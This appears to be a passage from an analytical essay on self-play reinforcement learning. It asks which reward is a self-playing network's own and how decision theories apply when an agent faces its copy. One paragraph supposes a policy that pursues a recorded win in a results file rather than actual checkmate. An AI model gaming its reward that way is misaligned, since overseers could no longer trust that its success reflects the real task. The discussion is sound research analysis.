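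These matches are a harder test than OpenAI Five's public games, because a single expert could return to any weakness he found. They are still much easier than the test KataGo failed. Niemeijer played 120 games in all, whereas an adversary trained like the one that beat KataGo could play a frozen copy of Ataraxos for as many games as its designers could run. The 20-game result shows that the policy served its side well against one of the best human players, but it doesn't set an upper limit on the policy's exploitability.

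## Which reward, if any, is the agent's own?

When KataGo lost to the ring attack, it was choosing moves that it predicted would win for its own side. That side is easy to identify when the opponent is a different program. In self-play, however, the same network receives both a win and a loss from every decisive game, and the question of which reward is its own has at least five answers.

One game of chess is enough to compare the possible answers. Suppose A and B, two copies of AlphaZero's network, play White and Black, and White gives checkmate on its 40th move, after 39 moves by Black. Now suppose the copies had instead switched sides after 20 moves each, with the position unchanged. What would A do?

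If two copies of AlphaZero, A playing White and B playing Black, swap sides after 20 moves, A will choose Black's moves with exactly the probabilities B would have used, provided each copy starts a fresh search on every turn. This is because the network's input describes the board from the point of view of the player about to move and doesn't record which copy made the earlier moves. A will try to break down the position it has just built, and someone watching only the board could not tell that the copies had swapped.

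The swap is a thought experiment, and the arguments drawn from it are original analysis, not published results. The five candidates give different accounts of it:

| Candidate for the agent's own reward | What counts as the agent | Amount in this game | What A should do after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward of the seat it occupies now | One copy | 1 as White, −1 as Black | Play to win as Black |
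| The total over all copies | The weights | 0 | Anything, since no move changes the total |
| The random-seat payoff | The policy, before it has a seat | 0 against itself | Whatever does well against the chosen opponent |
| The signal that updates the weights | The training process | 1 for 40 moves, −1 for 39 | Unspecified once training ends |
| None, because reward only shapes behaviour | The trained network | None | Whatever it has learned to do |

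### The seat a copy occupies now

If a copy's own reward is the reward for its current seat, A should play to win as White for 20 moves and then play to win as Black. AlphaZero would do the same. But this seems to give A a goal that reverses in the middle of a game, which isn't what people usually mean by a goal.

An example in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) suggests a reply. Two nationalists in different countries both believe "my country right or wrong", but they want different things because "my" refers to a different country for each of them. Armstrong concludes that identical agents can have distinct preferences if the preferences contain a pronoun. Such preferences are called self-locating because what they favour depends on who or where the agent is. "The player about to move should win" is a self-locating preference. A has this preference before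 and after the swap, and only the player it refers to changes.

A commenter on the online essay *Where do selfish values come from?* compares a reference to oneself to a file offset, a number that tells a computer how far into a file to look. The same offset finds different data on a different computer. Similarly, the input planes that mark the current player's pieces refer to a different side depending on whose turn it is. The essay lists three ways to build a selfish agent. The agent's goal can depend on what it perceives, contain a fixed description of the agent, or narrow as the agent makes observations. AlphaZero is closest to the first.

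The reward hypothesis is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's idea that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of some reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) treats a goal as a preference among histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and among lotteries over histories. It proves that a reward can represent such a preference exactly when the preference satisfies five axioms, and that this reward is unique up to a positive scale factor. Doubling every reward therefore leaves the goal unchanged, while reversing every sign produces the opposite goal.

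Bowling and colleagues distinguish the history an agent observes from the history its designer observes. They do not discuss self-play, but the distinction applies to it. When White wins a chess game by checkmate, the designer sees one history, for which White's reward is 1 and Black's is −1. No positive scale factor turns one reward into the other, so from the designer's point of view the two seats have opposite goals. The players see two different histories, one in which "I" give checkmate and one in which "my opponent" does. A single reward function can assign 1 to the first and −1 to the second, so the two copies of the policy can share one goal even though only one of them achieves it.

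A swap that A knows about in advance is harder to handle. If A cared only about the seat it currently occupies, it would build up White's attack for 20 moves and then have to defend against it. If A cared about its own result at the end of the game, it would weaken White before changing sides.

Another commenter on the essay describes a similar conflict. Someone is about to be copied, and one of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other copy. Before the copying, an egoist would prefer the option that produces two units. Afterwards, the choosing copy will take the one unit for itself. The egoist therefore has a reason to become a different kind of agent before being copied.

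AlphaZero avoids this conflict because it cannot represent a player changing sides mid-game. Its search keeps each player on the same colour until the game ends, and its input has no way to indicate a swap. The current seat's reward therefore describes AlphaZero's objective well, but it would poorly describe the objective of a system that could plan across a change of seats.

### Who keeps the reward after a swap?

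AlphaZero plays for the side to move partly because of how its designers labelled the training data. Silver and colleagues labelled each stored position with the game's outcome for the player about to move. If the two copies swapped seats mid-game, A's record would therefore consist of 20 moves labelled 1 and 19 labelled −1. The whole game would still contribute 40 positions labelled 1 and 39 labelled −1, so training would be the same as without the swap.

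The designers could have chosen differently. Suppose that the copies changed seats after move 20 in every training game and that a policy gradient updated the network. Suppose also that the network could see the move number, which Silver and colleagues do include in AlphaZero's chess input. There are at least three ways to assign the rewards when White wins:

| Reward follows | A's moves as White (1–20) | A's moves as Black (21–39) | What training encourages |
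|---|---|---|---|
| The seat at the time of each move | 1 | −1 | Playing for the side to move |
| The seat where the copy started | 1 | 1 | Playing to lose after the swap |
| The seat where the copy finished | −1 | −1 | Weakening one's own side before the swap |

A copy's behavior after a swap depends on whether the designers attach the reward to a seat or to a copy. The zero-sum game alone does not determine that behavior, because the rules of chess are the same in all three cases and the two copies' rewards for any result are always opposite.

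### Which copy is "me"?

Attaching the reward to a copy requires a definition of which later copy is the same one. Armstrong shows that this definition can matter even in a simple bet. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads, or two identical people in separate, identical rooms if it lands tails. It then offers each person a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Nobody can tell which case they are in, and because the two people are identical, they make the same decision.

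How much a person should pay for the coupon depends on whose gains count. Call the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and suppose that heads is equally likely to produce either of them. Armstrong defines two kinds of selfishness. If Sleeping Beauty is physically selfish, she cares only about the physical individual called Sleeping Beauty, so a world that contains only Snow White is worth nothing to her. If she is psychologically selfish, she also values Snow White when Snow White is the only one who exists, because the two have the same mind. At a price of x pounds, her expected gain in the two cases is

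$$\text{physically selfish: } \tfrac14(-x) + \tfrac14(0) + \tfrac12(1-x) = \tfrac12 - \tfrac34 x$$

$$\text{psychologically selfish: } \tfrac12(-x) + \tfrac12(1-x) = \tfrac12 - x$$

She should therefore pay up to 67 pence if she is physically selfish but only up to 50 pence if she is psychologically selfish. A person who cared about everyone's total gain would also pay up to 67 pence, because tails produces two winning coupons.

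In a note, Armstrong mentions a further variant, Sleeping Anti-Beauty, in which the two copies created by tails have antagonistic motives. This is the closest case to zero-sum self-play. If each copy subtracts the other's gain from its own, the two coupons cancel on tails and the purchase loses money on heads, so neither copy should pay anything. (This calculation extends Armstrong's, but it fits the note's remark that the psychologically selfish case is an even mixture of the antagonistic and fully altruistic ones.)

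Neither physical nor psychological selfishness gives A a natural reason to keep favoring White. A physically selfish copy would care about what happens to one process on one machine, but AlphaZero's network receives no information about which machine it is running on. Psychological continuity usually depends on memory, and the network keeps none from one move to the next. Whichever copy moves next receives the last few positions as input, so A's twentieth move is no more closely connected to A's later moves than to B's.

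OpenAI Five is different because each replica of the network keeps a memory throughout the game. If two replicas on opposing teams exchanged heroes and left their memories behind, the swap would again make no difference. If each kept its memory, it would join the new team with traces of the old team's observations and plans. That situation never occurred in training, so we can't confidently predict from any of the five candidates how the replica would play.

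Armstrong suspects that selfishness is not a stable concept, since an agent able to change its definition of selfishness would have a motive to do so. Armstrong also prefers to start from an agent's preferences and infer a useful concept of identity from them. On that approach, whether A is still White after the swap depends only on which result A's choices favour.

### Adding up both copies

The total reward of the two copies is the same for every policy. In the chess game it is 1 − 1 = 0, with or without the swap. So if we treat the weights the copies share as the agent, and this total as its reward, we cannot explain why AlphaZero plays well instead of moving at random.

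In Bowling and colleagues' terms, a reward that is always zero represents indifference between all histories. Indifference is a definite attitude, like being equally happy with an apple or a banana, and differs from having no view about how they compare. The total reward over all copies is always zero, so treating it as the weights' own reward attributes a definite but strange goal to them, under which two copies playing brilliantly is exactly as good as two copies playing nonsense.

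A defender of the total can reply that it is a sensible measure in other games, though uninformative in this one. OpenAI's researchers had to subtract the enemy team's average reward in Dota 2 because both teams could otherwise gain together. The total would also vary in chess if it were scored like a football league, with 3 points for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss. A decisive game would then produce 3 points in total and a draw only 2, so a policy playing both sides would get the highest total by never drawing. The traditional scores of 1, ½ and 0 always add up to 1, so their total ranks no policy above another, just as a total of zero does.

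Even under football scoring, ordinary self-play would not maximize the two seats' combined score, because it improves each seat's play while holding the other seat's policy fixed. Each copy might take more risks, since a draw would be worth less than an even chance of winning, but neither would gain by letting the other give checkmate. A group of copies could have the combined score as its goal, and a designer could train for it by rewarding every copy with the sum, but AlphaZero's designers did not do this.

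### A random seat against a chosen opponent

The random-seat payoff also covers both copies together, but it compares their policy with another one. Here the agent is the policy before its seat is assigned. The chess game alone doesn't measure the policy's quality, since the policy won from one seat and lost from the other. Ranking it requires a second policy as the opponent.

A policy that does well from a random seat must be able to play both colours, so it should play competently for Black after the swap, as long as its ordinary games have prepared it for the position. When both players are copies of the policy, those games do prepare it, because Black would have faced the same position without the swap. If A swapped seats with an eccentric human, it might inherit a position unlike any it had seen in training.

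How the random-seat payoff ranks policies depends on the opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper is the best policy against someone who always plays rock and the worst against someone who always plays scissors. If this payoff is the agent's own reward, the agent's aims seem to change whenever it meets a new opponent.

Bowling and colleagues define a goal without reference to the environment. If we treat the opponent as part of the environment, the player's goal can therefore stay fixed while the ranking of policies changes with the opponent. A player who wants to beat everyone may need different policies against different opponents, just as a traveller who wants to stay dry needs an umbrella only when it rains.

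This works only if someone specifies the opponent. If the goal is instead to prefer whichever of two policies beats the other, the preferences in rock-paper-scissors are cyclic. No reward can represent them because they violate transitivity, one of the five axioms. In a cyclic game, self-play's successive objectives therefore do not form a consistent goal.

The designer also decides how much each seat counts. *Against Self-Location* (2024) gives an example in which such weights determine what identical copies should do. Someone goes to sleep, and five copies of them are randomly assigned the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. Over the following year, each copy gets food in proportion to its number. When the copies wake, each bets on which number it has, without any information about its own size. If the aim is to maximise the copies' total winnings, they should all bet on 1, because two of the five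 will be right. If each copy's winnings are weighted by its body mass, they should all bet on 10, as long as the heaviest copy is more than twice as heavy as each of the two lightest.

The random-seat payoff gives each chess colour a weight of one half. Suppose a change to the policy's parameters would raise the expected reward by 0.03 as White and lower it by 0.04 as Black. With equal weights, the change is harmful because it lowers the average by 0.005. If the designers drew White's records twice as often as Black's, the weighted average would rise by about 0.007, and training would favour the change. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single reward can express only goals that are comparable and commensurable, meaning that one can be traded for another at some rate. The rules of chess set no rate for trading wins as White against wins as Black.

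### The number that updates the weights

On a more mechanical view, a network's own reward is whatever signal changes its weights. The agent is then the training process together with the weights it modifies. In the chess game, this process receives a 1 for each of White's moves and a −1 for each of Black's.

One network can have many training signals. Subtracting a baseline can turn White's reward of 1 into a signal of 0.6, but it would be odd to say the network's own reward had shrunk. When OpenAI raised the "team spirit" parameter in its Dota 2 training, each hero's signal changed while the goal of the game stayed the same. AlphaZero has no single training signal, because its outcome predictions and move choices are trained on different targets.

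A more serious problem is that the signals stop when training does. AlphaZero's weights were fixed when it played Stockfish, so no reward was updating them, but it still played to win. If the update signal were its only reward, it would have had no reward in those games. For the same reason, we can't use this answer to predict the effect of a swap between frozen copies.

The signal explains how the policy came to play as it does, even if it no longer affects the policy, but that explanation is about the network's history. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) describes the resulting tension as a puzzle about reward in humans and other animals. Reward is supposed to be both a simple signal that drives learning and what the agent is trying to achieve, and these may be different things. De Font-Reaulx proposes that reward signals are evidence about a separate quantity, which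 the mind estimates and tries to maximise. Similarly, the brain uses signals from the retina to estimate distances in the outside world.

AlphaZero separates the two roles similarly, although de Font-Reaulx does not make this comparison. The stored outcome z is evidence about how a position tends to turn out, and the forecast v is the network's estimate of this. During play, the search looks for moves with a high v for the player making them and does not use z.

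### Reward as a cause of behaviour, not a goal

Once the two roles are separate, one can say that no reward is the agent's own. In a policy gradient, a reward makes some actions more probable and others less so. The agent is the trained network, which may or may not have learned to represent the reward or pursue it. Researchers have to study the network to discover its goals, if it has any.

Training on wins also favours whatever reliably accompanies a win. A chess policy could earn the same rewards by pursuing checkmate, by pursuing the number 1 in a results file, or by following many habits that usually lead to checkmate. To tell the first two goals apart, someone would have to let the policy choose between giving checkmate and having the program record a win without one. AlphaZero never faces that choice, because its moves cannot edit the results file.

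The rewards do rule out some goals. A network that always played for White to win would lose its games as Black, and training would change it. So A is unlikely to keep favouring White after the swap, whatever else it has learned. The designers' sign convention determines which behaviour training strengthens. If a programmer reversed every sign by mistake, the same procedure would produce a policy that was good at getting checkmated, and nothing in its training would reveal the mistake.

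The complete AlphaZero program selects moves because it expects them to lead to a win. It does so partly because of the reward and partly because its designers wrote a search that compares moves by their expected results. Saying the same of a policy that acts without a search requires separate evidence, such as the signs of look-ahead in Leela's network. Even the complete program maximises its forecast of the result, which can be badly wrong, as KataGo's was.

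Language models have already learned from text what winning and rewards are before self-play begins. Self-play could therefore strengthen reasoning that is explicitly about winning, which could not have happened at the start of AlphaZero's training, when its weights were random. Before choosing a move, a model trained as in SPIRAL may write that it needs to win. That statement might describe the cause of the move, or it might only be a phrase that often came before good moves in training.

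Finding a representation of "mine" inside a network doesn't settle which reward, if any, is the agent's own either, since Othello-GPT has one and was never rewarded for winning. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* reports that a linear probe correctly classified squares as "mine", "yours" or empty up to 99.6% of the time, compared with about 75% for black, white or empty. "Mine" refers to the player about to move, so it switches between black and white as the turn changes. Some of the model's attention heads, which gather information from earlier moves, attend only to that player's moves, and others attend only to the opponent's. Each of these heads therefore switches between odd-numbered and even-numbered moves when the turn changes.

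### Can an observer work out the reward from the play?

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for rewards that would make an agent's observed behaviour sensible. One might try it on AlphaZero's games if nobody knew how its designers had assigned its rewards. This inference is much harder when the behaviour depends on an opponent.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player's moves may not reveal whether it is trying to win. Suppose both players choose each option one third of the time, as two players trying to win would in equilibrium. Against such an opponent, every option earns the same on average, so the observations fit equally well with a player who is trying to lose or who does not care about the result. More games would not help, because all three kinds of player would continue to produce the same data.

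Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, prove a general result of this kind. They consider a leader, who commits to a policy, and a follower, who responds to it imperfectly. The follower chooses option b with probability

$$\nu(b) = \frac{e^{\eta\,\bar r(b)}}{\sum_{b'} e^{\eta\,\bar r(b')}}$$

where r̄(b) is the option's average reward against the leader's policy, and a higher η means fewer mistakes. For some games, they show, no single leader policy reveals enough about the follower's reward to let the leader choose well, even with unlimited observations. Their solution is to vary the leader's policy. In rock-paper-scissors with η = 4, a leader who plays rock half the time and the other options a quarter of the time each would see clear differences:

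| What the follower wants | Against one third each | Against the half-rock policy: rock, paper, scissors |
|---|---|---|
| To win | One third each | 24%, 67%, 9% |
| To lose | One third each | 24%, 9%, 67% |
| Neither | One third each | One third each |

Bergerault and colleagues' method chooses informative policies as it goes. The loss from relying on the estimated reward shrinks roughly as 1/√K after K observations, so halving it takes about four times as many observations. They tested the method on simulated games, including one in which rangers must anticipate where poachers will go.

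The method relies on a follower who adapts to each new policy, but a frozen network does not adapt. In rock-paper-scissors, it would keep choosing its options with the same probabilities. In chess, an observer can instead set up any position and see what the network does. If AlphaZero gives checkmate in one as White, and does the same with the colours reversed, it is not playing for a fixed colour or trying to lose. This would also be very surprising from a player indifferent to the result.

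Other methods infer more about rewards from passive observation by making stronger assumptions. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes inference from Nash equilibrium play as generally ill-posed, and notes that researchers increasingly assume slightly random play instead. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that rewards in games generally cannot be identified without additional assumptions. If the game is zero-sum and the rewards have a suitably simple structure, they can be identified up to an additive constant. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) recovers rewards from slightly random play in zero-sum games, assuming that the payoffs are linear.

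These zero-sum methods assume that the players' rewards are opposed, so they cannot be used to find out whether each copy is playing for its own seat or for a total. Adding a constant to the rewards also matters more here than usual. Whether a loss is worth −1 or 0 doesn't change how a chess player should play, provided a draw is worth the midpoint between a loss and a win, but it does change whether the two copies' rewards sum to 0 or to another number.

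Several of the five candidates would remain possible even with perfect inference. Suppose an observer established that the network always acts as if giving checkmate were worth 1 and being checkmated were worth −1. Someone who thinks the agent is a copy would call this the reward of its current seat, while someone who thinks the agent is a policy would average it over both seats. A third person could accept every prediction but deny that the network wants anything. All three would expect the same moves in every position, so the network's games could not show which of them is right.

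A swap announced in advance could at least distinguish a copy that plays for its current seat from one that plays for the seat where it will finish. AlphaZero has no input for such an announcement, so it would play as if none had been made. An informative experiment would require training a network on games with announced swaps. The designers would first have to decide which copy receives which reward after a swap, and that decision would largely determine the result.

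## What should a player choose if it knows its opponent is its copy?

AlphaZero's input doesn't indicate who its opponent is, so it can't take into account that it is playing a copy. A language model's prompt can state that the other player runs on the same weights, and a person can imagine facing a perfect duplicate. Whether such a player should use this fact depends on whether the copy would also choose differently if the player did. Philosophers have argued about this since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle called Newcomb's problem, but they have mostly used games in which both players can gain.

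### Does one copy's choice settle the other's?

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) begins with a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins. Each twin sits in a separate room and either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The twins know that they reason the same way, but neither can affect the other.

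A causal decision theorist judges an act by what it would bring about. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1981) starts from the idea that a rational person considers what would happen if they performed each act. The twins are in separate rooms and can't affect each other's choices, so defecting earns a twin an extra $1,000 whatever the other does. A causal decision theorist therefore defects.

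An evidential decision theorist judges an act by what they would expect if they learned they had done it. *The Logic of Decision* by Richard Jeffrey, as quoted in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, equates preferring an act with preferring the news of it, "for you make the news". An evidential reasoner therefore cooperates, because learning that they had cooperated would be good news, since their twin would almost certainly have cooperated too.

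Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function. Both twins compute the same function, so if it returns "cooperate", both cooperate. A functional reasoner chooses the output with the best results, so it also cooperates. Unlike an evidential reasoner, it ignores correlations that do not come from a shared computation. Suppose a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential reasoner avoids smoking because smoking is evidence of having the lesion, but a functional reasoner smokes because the lesion does not depend on the computation that produces its decision.

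In symbols, the three theories choose the act a that maximises one of these expected values:

$$\text{evidential: } \mathbb{E}[V \mid A=a] \qquad \text{causal: } \mathbb{E}[V \mid \mathrm{do}(A=a)] \qquad \text{functional: } \mathbb{E}[V \mid \mathrm{do}(F(x)=a)]$$

V is the value of the outcome, A is the physical act, and F(x) is the output of the player's decision function when it observes x. "Do" means setting a quantity from outside and changing only what depends on it.

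Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, defends defecting even if the players are certain to decide alike. He argues that a player's own choice doesn't affect whether they get the million, so cooperating only gives up $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that twins who reason this way leave with $1,000 each, while twins who cooperate leave with a million each.

### Every strategy earns zero

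Suppose a player and its exact copy play rock-paper-scissors once. If the player assumes that choosing a strategy π also fixes the copy's strategy, it compares the expected payoff u(π, π) across strategies. This payoff is zero for every strategy, for the same reason that changing both copies together cannot raise a policy's reward in training. An evidential or functional reasoner therefore has no reason to prefer the equilibrium strategy to always playing rock.

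Leslie (1991) illustrates how a choice could fix a copy's choice by imagining an exact double in the other half of the universe. If Leslie throws a stone, so does the double, so Leslie can "quasi-cause" a throw there by making one here. This doesn't help in rock-paper-scissors, because whatever a player gains by its own choice, it loses by the copy's. Decision theories can be compared by how much they earn in the twin prisoner's dilemma, but here they all earn the same.

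A causal reasoner treats the copy's strategy as fixed and looks for a best response to it, but it also knows that the copy reasons the same way. In rock-paper-scissors, if it is inclined to play rock, it should expect the copy to play rock too, so paper looks better. It should then expect paper, so scissors looks better, and so on. It has no reason to change its mind only if it plays each option with probability one third.

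Philosophers call a choice of this kind ratifiable. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), define a policy as ratifiable if every action it uses is optimal given that the player follows that policy. They note that in a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when two players using it are in a Nash equilibrium. This recommendation is weaker than it may sound. Every option earns the same against a copy that mixes equally, so the player has no positive reason to mix equally itself.

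These conclusions depend on three assumptions. The copies must be in identical situations, or choosing a strategy for one would not choose it for the other. They must be able to use mixed strategies, which randomise between options, because a causal reasoner limited to a single option would never find a stable one. Their random draws must also be independent. If both used the same random number, a copy that drew rock would know that the other had too, and would gain by switching to paper. Equal mixing would then also be unstable, although every strategy would still score zero if both copies stuck to it.

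The player is no longer indifferent between strategies if it is slightly unsure who its opponent is. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the opponent is a stranger who knows the player's strategy and plays the best response to it. Always playing rock then has an expected reward of −0.01. Playing rock half the time and each other option a quarter of the time has an expected reward of −0.0025. The equilibrium strategy still has an expected reward of 0, so it is now the best choice, even for a player that treats its choice as determining its copy's. If the stranger instead always plays rock, the best choice is to always play paper.

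### Copies that know their seats

In chess the copies are never in identical situations, because one moves first and the other replies. Matching pennies shows the difference more simply. Two players each show heads or tails. The Matcher wins 1 from the Mismatcher if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. A policy for this game has two parts, the probability p of showing heads as Matcher and the probability q of showing heads as Mismatcher. When one policy plays both seats, the Matcher's expected reward is

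$$(2p-1)(2q-1)$$

A player's expected payoff against its copy from a known seat can be anything from −1 to 1. If it chooses a whole policy before learning its seat, it expects zero whichever policy it picks, because it is equally likely to get either seat. Once it knows its seat, it is no longer indifferent between policies.

If the Matcher believes that its choice fixes the whole policy, it should choose to show heads from both seats and win every time. If the Mismatcher believes the same, it should choose a policy that shows heads from one seat and tails from the other. They cannot both succeed, because one policy cannot do both. The argument for indifference depends on the copies reaching the same conclusion, but here they reason from different information and reach different conclusions.

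The functional formula allows for this through the observation x. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that when the observation changes, the player sets a different output of the function. In matching pennies, the Matcher sets F(Matcher) and leaves F(Mismatcher) unchanged, unless it has reason to think the two are linked. If they are not linked, a functional reasoner looks for a best response, as a causal reasoner does.

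The two copies' choices may still be linked because the copies share weights, so a copy that leans towards heads in one seat has some evidence that the other leans towards heads too. *Embedded Agency* (2019) mentions the idea of treating exact copies as completely under one's "logical control", but describes the general problem as one where parts of the world only approximately resemble the agent. Copies in different seats are a good example of this. Nobody has a general method for deciding how far one such choice depends on another, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

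### The Prisoner's Dilemma pulls both ways

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, whether one copy changes or both do makes a large difference. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. If one player cooperates with probability a and the other with probability b, and they draw independently, the first player's expected reward is

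$$u(a,b) = 1 - a + 4b - ab$$

Suppose both copies cooperate with probability c. If only the first copy's probability changes, the slope of its reward is −1 − c. This is negative for every c from 0 to 1, so a player that treats its copy's choice as fixed should defect. If both probabilities change together, each copy's reward is 1 + 3c − c², with a slope of 3 − 2c. This is positive for every c from 0 to 1, so a player that believes its choice determines its copy's choice should cooperate.

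| Probability of cooperating, c | Each copy's expected reward | Slope if one copy changes | Slope if both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | −1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The slopes differ by 4 − c, which is what one copy gains when the other becomes more cooperative. A copy that changed alone but received the sum of both players' rewards would also have a slope of 3 − 2c, because its reward would include its own loss of 1 + c and the other's gain of 4 − c. In a symmetric zero-sum game, the loss and the gain are always equal, so the corresponding slope is zero.

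*Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) uses this equivalence to train agents to cooperate. The agent learns against a "detective", an opponent that approximates the best response to it. In a separate update, the agent plays itself, and the program credits the first player's reward to both players' moves. Aghajohari and colleagues prove that in a symmetric game this update points in the same direction as training two copies that share their rewards.

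In a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated for six rounds, an agent trained with the self-play update learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the opponent's last move. Without the update, the agent also learned to repeat the opponent's last move but defected in the first round, so it did not cooperate with its own copy. In the Coin Game, players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone. Agents trained with the update averaged 0.33 against themselves there, close to the 0.34 that two unconditional cooperators earn, though this result comes from only three training runs.

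The paper's main text states that the self-play update has no effect in zero-sum games because its gradient is zero, but the proof in its appendix covers only symmetric zero-sum games. If the first player in chess were always White, the game would be asymmetric and the gradient would generally not be zero. It would push the policy to play better as White and worse as Black, since both raise White's reward. Assigning the colours at random would make the gradient zero, but only on average over games.

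### Do reinforcement learners reason causally or evidentially?

Reinforcement learners can act as if they followed a decision theory, though they don't need one to learn from rewards. Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which estimate the reward of each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. One of their examples is Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the player to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Lewis shows that the Prisoner's Dilemma has the same structure, with each player's choice serving as the prediction of the other's.

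In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor knows the player's policy but not the action it will draw. If the policy takes one box with probability p, the rewards are:

| Action | With probability p | With probability 1 − p | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10 | 0 | 10p |
| Take both boxes | 15 | 5 | 5 + 10p |

Taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one at every p, but always taking both earns only 5 per game, compared with 10 for always taking one. Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner keeps trying every action, has accurate estimates in the long run and settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable. Here the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so the learner ends up acting like a causal reasoner.

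*Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018) finds that a learner that repeats whatever was followed by high rewards in similar problems will behave like an evidential reasoner. This is compatible with the apparently opposite result above, because the outcome depends on what the predictor can predict. If it predicts the action itself with a fixed accuracy, players who take one box usually find it full, and players who take both usually find that box empty. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary learning problem. The learner then finds that taking one box earns more money.

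The same is true of two copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. If they draw their actions independently, each cooperating with probability c, a copy averages 3c when it cooperates and 1 + 4c when it defects, so the learner moves towards defecting. If both copies use the same random number, the same learning rule moves the learner towards cooperating, because cooperating is always followed by a reward of 3 and defecting by a reward of 1.

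When the copies draw their actions independently, an evidential reasoner that already knows c learns nothing about its copy's draw from its own. Its copy matches it with probability c when it cooperates and 1 − c when it defects, which averages 50%. Lewis calculates that with stakes of a thousand and a million, causal and evidential decision theory recommend different actions only if this average exceeds 50.05%, and he remarks that players who choose at random may not reach even this threshold. An evidential reasoner choosing a single action therefore defects. If it is choosing the value of c, it cooperates, because it learns its copy's policy from that choice.

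A player learning against its copy can also settle on the worse option. In a coordination game described by Bell and colleagues, two players each get 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing b is ratifiable, because a player who switched alone would get nothing. A player who assumed that its choice determined the copy's would choose a.

An ε-greedy learner never settles on a policy against a copy. It chooses the option with the highest estimate except for an occasional random try, so it cannot play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, which is the only ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues also tried a version in which a loss scores −10 and a win scores 1. In their experiments, a learner that randomises more gradually kept changing its policy, though they could not prove that it would never settle.

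Bell and colleagues leave policy gradient methods to future work. Ordinary self-play updates each copy as if the other were fixed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with independent draws, its slope is therefore −1 − c, so it moves towards defection.

### Does the training rule settle how a trained agent would reason?

A learner can end up taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem without representing causes. Bell and colleagues' theorem concerns which policies training can converge to, so it doesn't show that the trained agent reasons causally. Similarly, the self-play update treats the opposing copy as fixed, but the trained network won't necessarily do so on a new problem.

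Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, separates an agent's reasoning from that of the overseer who rewards it. The agent's own decision theory determines its choice if the overseer sees how much money the agent made and rewards it accordingly. If the overseer sees only the choice and has to estimate the money, the overseer's theory determines the choice instead. For example, if Newcomb's predictor is right 90% of the time, an evidential overseer would value one box at $900,000 and both boxes at $101,000, so even a causal agent would take one box to get the higher score. A causal overseer would score taking both boxes $1,000 higher than taking one.

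In chess or rock-paper-scissors, the reward depends on the actual result, as it does when the overseer sees the money, so by analogy the agent's own reasoning would determine its choice. Oesterheld's proofs don't cover the dependence between copies that run the same program, though he expects the results to carry over. He also leaves open which decision theory, if any, describes existing reinforcement learning algorithms.

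Zero-sum self-play provides little evidence about how the agent reasons. A causal reasoner can settle on equilibrium play against a copy, and evidential and functional reasoners have no reason to avoid it, so a policy that plays the equilibrium could come from any of them. Training does discourage a policy from choosing carelessly because it is indifferent between moves. If a network always played rock because every move seemed equally good against a copy, and then occasionally tried paper, the update would make paper more probable. A language model could therefore learn to play well against its copy while still writing, if asked, that its choice of strategy makes no difference.

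A single Prisoner's Dilemma after training would be more informative, provided the model knew whether it was facing a copy. If it defected against the copy, it might be reasoning causally, or it might have learned from zero-sum games to treat the other player's gain as its own loss. If it cooperated, it might expect the copy to do the same, or it might value the other player's reward. Researchers could separate these two explanations by having it play a stranger whose choice was unrelated to its own. A model that valued both rewards equally would still cooperate, but one that cooperated only because it expected its copy to do the same would defect.
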